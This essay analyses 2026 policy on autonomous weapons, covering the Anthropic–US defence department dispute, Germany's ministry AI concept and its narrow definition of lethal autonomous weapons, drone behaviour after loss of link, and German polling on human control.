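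In February 2026, US war secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use, and gave it until 27 February. The company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the armed forces six months to replace them, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the deadline, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with Hegseth's department.

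The dispute shows that a supplier's conditions are meant seriously and have practical effects. Anthropic accepted the loss of a major customer, and Hegseth is unlikely to have fought over a restriction that made no difference. A manufacturer can also act much faster than 128 states, and it often knows the weaknesses of its product better than the officers who use it.

Even so, the conditions are a poor substitute for law. They bind only one company's customers, and a government can switch to another supplier. OpenAI's published contract terms ruled out letting its models direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, and the department can rewrite its policy. A company can also drop its conditions, for instance under new owners or when money is short, and on a secret military network it may have little way to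 check how officers use its model. Small drones don't need a large language model to recognise a tank, so a refusal by Anthropic would not affect most of the weapons discussed in Geneva.

The conditions also did not cover the use of AI that has caused the most concern. The day after the deadline, American forces began attacking Iran with the help of Maven and Claude. As far as anyone knows, people approved the targets, including the school in Minab. The strike would therefore have complied with Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it could have gone ahead unchanged even if the company had won the dispute completely.

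The Friedensgutachten's view that power outweighed morality in this affair is true of how the government treated Anthropic, but Hegseth's side could also appeal to a principle. In a democracy, elected politicians should decide how the armed forces fight, and an unelected company should not overrule them. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to a company that wants to loosen the limits. But it supports putting the limits into law. "Every lawful use" restricts an army only as far as the law does, and states have put off until 2028 the question of whether to make human control legally binding.

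## What Germany requires of its own forces

Germany backed a binding treaty before the November conference and signalled there that it would accept less, but it can set stricter rules for its own forces without the consent of Russia, the United States or any other country. For years it wrote hardly any such rules. Sauer complained that partner countries had published official positions on autonomous weapons and that Germany had nothing comparable. The defence ministry finally produced such a position in spring 2026.

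### Which weapons the government rejects

The German federal government stated its policy most briefly in *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), its answer to 18 questions from the far-right AfD, which the Bundestag printed on 1 April 2026 as Drucksache 21/5169. The answer distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government rejects only the fully autonomous weapons and wants an international ban on them. It wants rules for weapons with autonomous functions. Its yearly disarmament report, *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, describes this as a two-tier approach that Germany pursues with France and a group of eleven states. The report describes the weapons to be banned as those that operate "completely" outside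 human control.

How much a ban on weapons outside human control forbids depends on how much influence a person must have for a weapon to count as under control. A ban only on weapons completely outside human control would rule out hardly anything an army might want to buy, because a person launches even the most independent drone and normally chooses the area and the kind of target. The NGO Article 36 made the same point to the British government in 2013.

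The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, agreed with the foreign office, is narrower still. Like the 2014 version that Altmann criticised, it covers only weapons that learn and are meant primarily for lethal force against persons alone. The weapon must also perceive its surroundings and its internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally and evaluate the result, all without any human influence and control. The definition does not mention self-awareness, which the German delegation had added in 2018. Perceiving an "internal state" is a much easier condition to meet, since any drone with a battery gauge does it. However, the weapon must also meet all the other conditions.

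Four examples show how much this leaves out. In each, nobody approves the individual target.

| Weapon | German ministry's definition | Geneva definition of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts military radars | Not covered, because it attacks vehicles | Covered |
| Drone that hunts soldiers with software fixed before launch | Not covered, because it does not learn | Covered |
| Drone that hunts soldiers and lorries and learns from each attack | Not covered, because it does not attack persons alone | Covered |
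| Drone that hunts only soldiers and learns, in an area set by an officer | Probably not covered, because the officer has some influence | Covered |

Germany joined the consensus in September, so it now has two definitions. The Geneva definition is closer to general usage. The Bundestag's research service found in *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) that most definitions are based on the critical functions and do not require the weapon to learn or to attack only people.

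The Bundeswehr must still keep weapons with autonomous functions under human control, even if they fall outside the narrow definition. But because the definition is so narrow, ministers who say that Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons may be referring only to a kind of machine that nobody has built.

In its answer to the AfD, the German government explained little about how it keeps control of the weapons it accepts. The party asked whether German weapons would become less effective against drone swarms over which people no longer have significant control. The government saw no such danger and said the Bundeswehr always uses AI in line with the law and its rules of engagement. It referred back to this reply when the AfD asked who is responsible if faulty software attacks civilians, how the Bundestag can decide on the rules of engagement, and what the government had learned from the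 long dispute over armed drones.

Only one answer dealt with loitering munitions. Ministers called NATO's deterrence essential, including with AI-supported munitions of this kind, but did not mention who selects the target. The omission may not have been evasive, because the AfD had asked about an arms race. In another question, the party assumed that Germany bans fully autonomous attacks and asked how the government would protect this ban when adopting American or British technical standards. Ministers neither confirmed nor denied that such a ban exists, and pointed to NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI.

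### Control without interaction

Table.Media reported that the ministry (BMVg) planned to publish its AI concept by the end of 2025. The concept came into force on 9 April 2026. The original is classified, but a public version is available as the BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). A week before the concept came into force, ministers told parliament that it had 46 pages plus annexes and included a roadmap. The public version has 36 pages before the annexes and no roadmap section. A different layout may account for some of the missing pages, but the ministry probably cut something.

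In the concept, the ministry obliges itself and the Bundeswehr to ensure human judgement and control over weapons with autonomous functions. It concedes that states have not agreed on what this means in practice and adopts a position it shares with France. People must have proper training, understand how the weapon works and interacts with its surroundings, and be able to assess and monitor its reliability. They must set the rules for its use and define each mission precisely, including the aim, types of target, duration and area. They must also test the weapon, review its legality, answer for the decision to use it, and keep it within a responsible chain of command.

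The list covers much of what Dahlmann and colleagues call control by design, but it is weaker on control in use. It does not require anyone to approve a target, have a minimum time to examine it, or be able to recall the weapon. The ministry introduces the list with "among other things", so an officer could add such conditions, but the public text does not require it. The radar-hunting munition over a town could meet nearly all of the requirements. Its critics would have to argue that the staff do not really understand how it will interact with a place they cannot see.

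Under the concept, human control is "not to be equated with human interaction". According to the BMVg, people take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires their involvement. How much interaction is necessary depends on the operation, and it may be less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

This is close to Sauer's idea that control should vary with the setting, and air defence at sea is a good reason to vary it. But Sauer also set lower limits, for infantry in towns and for weapons that select people by their physical features. The ministry adopted the idea of varying control but left out both limits, at least in public. It has therefore met Dahlmann's demand for a national concept, but not her demand for a red line.

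The concept also contains a tension that ministry officials have not resolved. A few paragraphs before separating control from interaction, they write that AI supports decisions and is not an "autonomous decider". The Bundeswehr (2026) also says on its website that people will continue to make the important decisions. Both statements are compatible with a drone that picks its own target only if the important decision is the one to launch it, and readers of the website are unlikely to understand it that way.

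In other respects, the ministry requires more of its own forces than states agreed on in Geneva. For safety-critical AI, it requires a complete, unalterable record of how the system reached its decisions. This resembles the records Altmann wants for checking a treaty, and it would meet the traceability provision that the Geneva experts removed in September. Staff who did not develop the system must validate it, and again after it is retrained. In critical areas, soldiers must keep practising without AI so that they can take over when it fails, which addresses one of Klaus's worries about staff losing their skills.

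How strict these rules are will depend on details. High-risk systems must pass a test without a single failure, but a system that passes 300 cases could still have an error rate of almost 1 per cent. The ministry also wants to update weapons frequently, even during missions, and each retrained version needs a new validation. The officials in charge will feel some pressure to keep these checks short, because under the concept they should not substantially restrict or delay the use of AI and should consider the risks of doing without it.

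The ministry wants a named "person or system component" to be responsible for every decision made with AI. This rule may mean that engineers should be able to find the faulty part. Taken literally, though, it contradicts both the Geneva principle that people cannot transfer accountability to machines and the ministry's own requirement that people answer for the use of weapons.

### Suppressive fire

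The ministry has given two examples of attacks without further human interaction. *Autonome Waffen* (Eckert 2026), an article for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, reports that the first was a system on a ship. Once a person has released it, the system would fight incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. Nearly everyone in the German debate accepts this for missiles and drones. Attack boats are different because they may have a crew, and the Böll report exempts only defences against incoming munitions.

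In its second example, which goes further, the ministry could imagine "suppressive fire against enemy positions" to rescue soldiers who have been cut off. Suppressive fire keeps the enemy under cover so that others can move, and it is often aimed at a place where people are hiding. The ministry's short description does not specify whether a person or the machine would select the target. If a soldier marks a trench and a machine keeps firing at it, a person has selected the target, and the main question is whether somebody can stop the fire when the enemy surrenders. If the machine detects muzzle flashes and fires at them on its own, it also selects the target. That would be much like connecting MANTIS to artillery, which the Böll report rejects.

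The ministry's spokeswoman told CORRECTIV that the decision to use military force remains with people. She did not specify which steps of an attack a person must decide, and said the ministry could not make a general statement about what human control means in practice. But officers, manufacturers and voters need such a statement, because rules for an emergency have to be worked out beforehand.

Eckert concludes that the government now interprets human control more broadly than in 2020. The government wrote then that a human must decide on, control and answer for "the use as such", with its limits and conditions, and that the decision to use lethal force in particular must stay with people. The change is smaller than it looks, because "the use as such" could already mean the whole mission instead of each shot, and the spokeswoman still uses almost the same words about lethal force. German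 diplomats had also argued for years that an operator does not need constant physical control. But the ministry now openly separates control from interaction and gives an example in which the targets are probably people.

### A drone that loses its link

In 2025 the Bundeswehr began buying loitering munitions for trials from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark, and in February 2026 the Bundestag approved a purchase of attack drones. The ministry's rules have to cover weapons such as Helsing's HX-2. When Helsing presented the drone in December 2024, it said that the HX-2 could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a signal or a continuous data link, and that a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions.

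An operator cannot veto an attack once the link to the drone has failed, so the company's two claims are compatible only if the operator makes the critical decision before then. This is plausible for terminal guidance, in which the drone "re-identifies" a vehicle that the operator has already picked, but much less plausible if the drone "searches for" a vehicle by itself. The sales material covers both functions in one sentence, and the same drone may be able to do both.

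The difference matters more over longer distances. Helsing gives the HX-2 a range of up to 100 kilometres and a top speed of 220 kilometres an hour. If jamming cuts the link halfway through the longest flight, the drone still has almost 14 minutes to fly at top speed. A lorry can drive nine kilometres in that time, so a target picked before the link failed may be far away. The drone then has to either abort the attack or search for that target or a similar one.

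The ministry's concept does not settle what a drone should do when jamming prevents human involvement. People are to take part in an attack "whenever possible", so the rule stops applying in a situation where it is needed. The sentence about cities suggests that a drone over a town should need more human involvement than one over the sea, but it does not oblige the drone to break off the attack. The classified version or the rules of engagement may contain such an obligation, but the public cannot check.

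The ministry at first kept the manufacturers' names secret. They are now known, but the facts that would show how much control people have are still missing. The AfD asked whether the Bundeswehr makes companies such as Helsing and Rheinmetall disclose their source code. The federal government replied that its contracts include provisions for key technologies, which could mean full access to the code or none. When asked about training data from Helsing and Stark, it said such data are stored on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. This helps protect the data from foreign spies, but parliament cannot learn from the answer how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier or what it does when it has no communications link.

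An army has some good reasons for secrecy here. An enemy who knows which shapes the software looks for can build decoys. But knowing that German drones break off attacks over towns when they lose contact would help an enemy much less, and it would help the residents of those towns a good deal. An enemy might jam the drones there on purpose, and the Bundeswehr would then have to abandon some attacks. The ministry could accept losing those attacks or explain why it won't.

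### Whether Germany has crossed a threshold

In 2025 Marischka could not tell whether the Bundeswehr had already bought autonomous weapons. Documents from 2026 give a partial answer. The ministry allows attacks without human interaction in principle, and a supplier offers a drone that can carry them out. Nothing published so far shows that the Bundeswehr has activated a free search for ground targets, trained soldiers to use one, or plans to use one in a particular situation. In air defence, it has long had systems that can attack without human interaction, Patriot and MANTIS, and few participants in this debate want that reversed.

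The title of Fersen (2026), *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* ("Germany is leaving the door open on lethal autonomous weapons"), describes the policy well. Fersen's demand that every step of military violence remain exclusively in human hands would be hard to reconcile with a frigate's defences. But the anti-militarists are right to worry, even though the evidence does not prove their claim, because the ministry could later permit a free search without changing the public concept, buying a new drone or asking the Bundestag again. It would need only an order and perhaps a software update.

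The Bundestag has some influence because, as the government points out, every armed deployment of the Bundeswehr needs a specific mandate, in which the Bundestag sets the framework. Such a mandate could require drones to break off an attack if they have no link to their operator. But members would first have to know what to require, and the ministry's concept evidently did not make this clear enough. In autumn 2026, half a year after the concept came into force, a member of parliament asked the Bundestag's research service when a person's part in an attack amounts to effective and legally sufficient control.

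Marxsen (2026), in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, also thinks that human control needs a more precise definition and wants Germany to press hard for international rules. Germany can begin with the definition. If it required its own loitering munitions to break off attacks over inhabited areas unless a person had already picked the target, its diplomats could show other states a rule that an army already follows.

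### What Germans say they want

Such a rule would probably be popular, although polls on the subject are harder to interpret than they look. Masuhr and Schaal (2026), in *Die Einschläge kommen näher* ("the impacts are getting closer"), analyse a survey by the Bundeswehr University in Hamburg and GIDS. The polling company Civey questioned 2,500 people across Germany online between August and December 2025, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

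Of those asked, 87 per cent want people to keep control over AI systems, while 76 per cent think protecting soldiers' lives should come before doubts about autonomous systems and 4 per cent disagree. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 per cent agreed with both statements. Yet when Civey asked about "autonomous weapon systems (such as drones)", 41 per cent rejected them and 27 per cent approved. Masuhr and Schaal call it a paradox that people demand both the greatest possible protection through autonomy and the greatest possible control over it.

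Much of the paradox comes from the survey questions. Respondents did not have to choose between protecting soldiers and keeping human control. A remotely piloted drone protects its pilot and leaves the pilot in charge, so a person can consistently want both. An "autonomous system" may also be a vehicle that carries wounded soldiers away from the front, which many opponents of autonomous weapons would welcome. The question about soldiers weighs their lives against "doubts" without mentioning that those doubts are partly about other people's lives. The two researchers acknowledge that future surveys should also ask about protecting civilians.

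Wording also affects answers to the question about weapons. When Civey stated explicitly that the machine would decide on lethal attacks, rejection rose by about ten points to roughly 51 per cent, and approval fell by about ten to roughly 17 per cent. The gap grew from 14 points to about 34. Most drones people have seen in the news have a pilot, so some respondents may have understood only from the second version what they were being asked to approve. A frightening word alone could also have caused the shift, but the first explanation is simpler.

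People seem to distinguish between AI giving advice and AI deciding about someone's life, in medicine as well as in war. Forty-nine per cent like the idea of AI helping doctors with a diagnosis, while 43 per cent take a negative view of letting it decide on life support. Just over half consider Germany's own military AI systems important, and only about a quarter want to ban AI from weapons altogether.

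The 87 per cent figure is the least useful for policy, because hardly anyone opposes human control when no drawback is mentioned. Masuhr and Schaal cite a February 2026 poll for Politico in which respondents were told that human decisions are slower and AI decisions less transparent. Germans then preferred human decisions by 47 to 33 per cent.

The respondents also answered months before the ministry's concept appeared. Many of them presumably pictured a person looking at a target and saying yes or no. The ministry can now cite their answers to support a kind of control that works without this person, and Altmann can cite them to support a ban. To find out who is right, Civey would have to ask whether an HX-2 that loses its link before anyone has picked a target should search for one by itself or break off, even if breaking off leaves German soldiers under fire.
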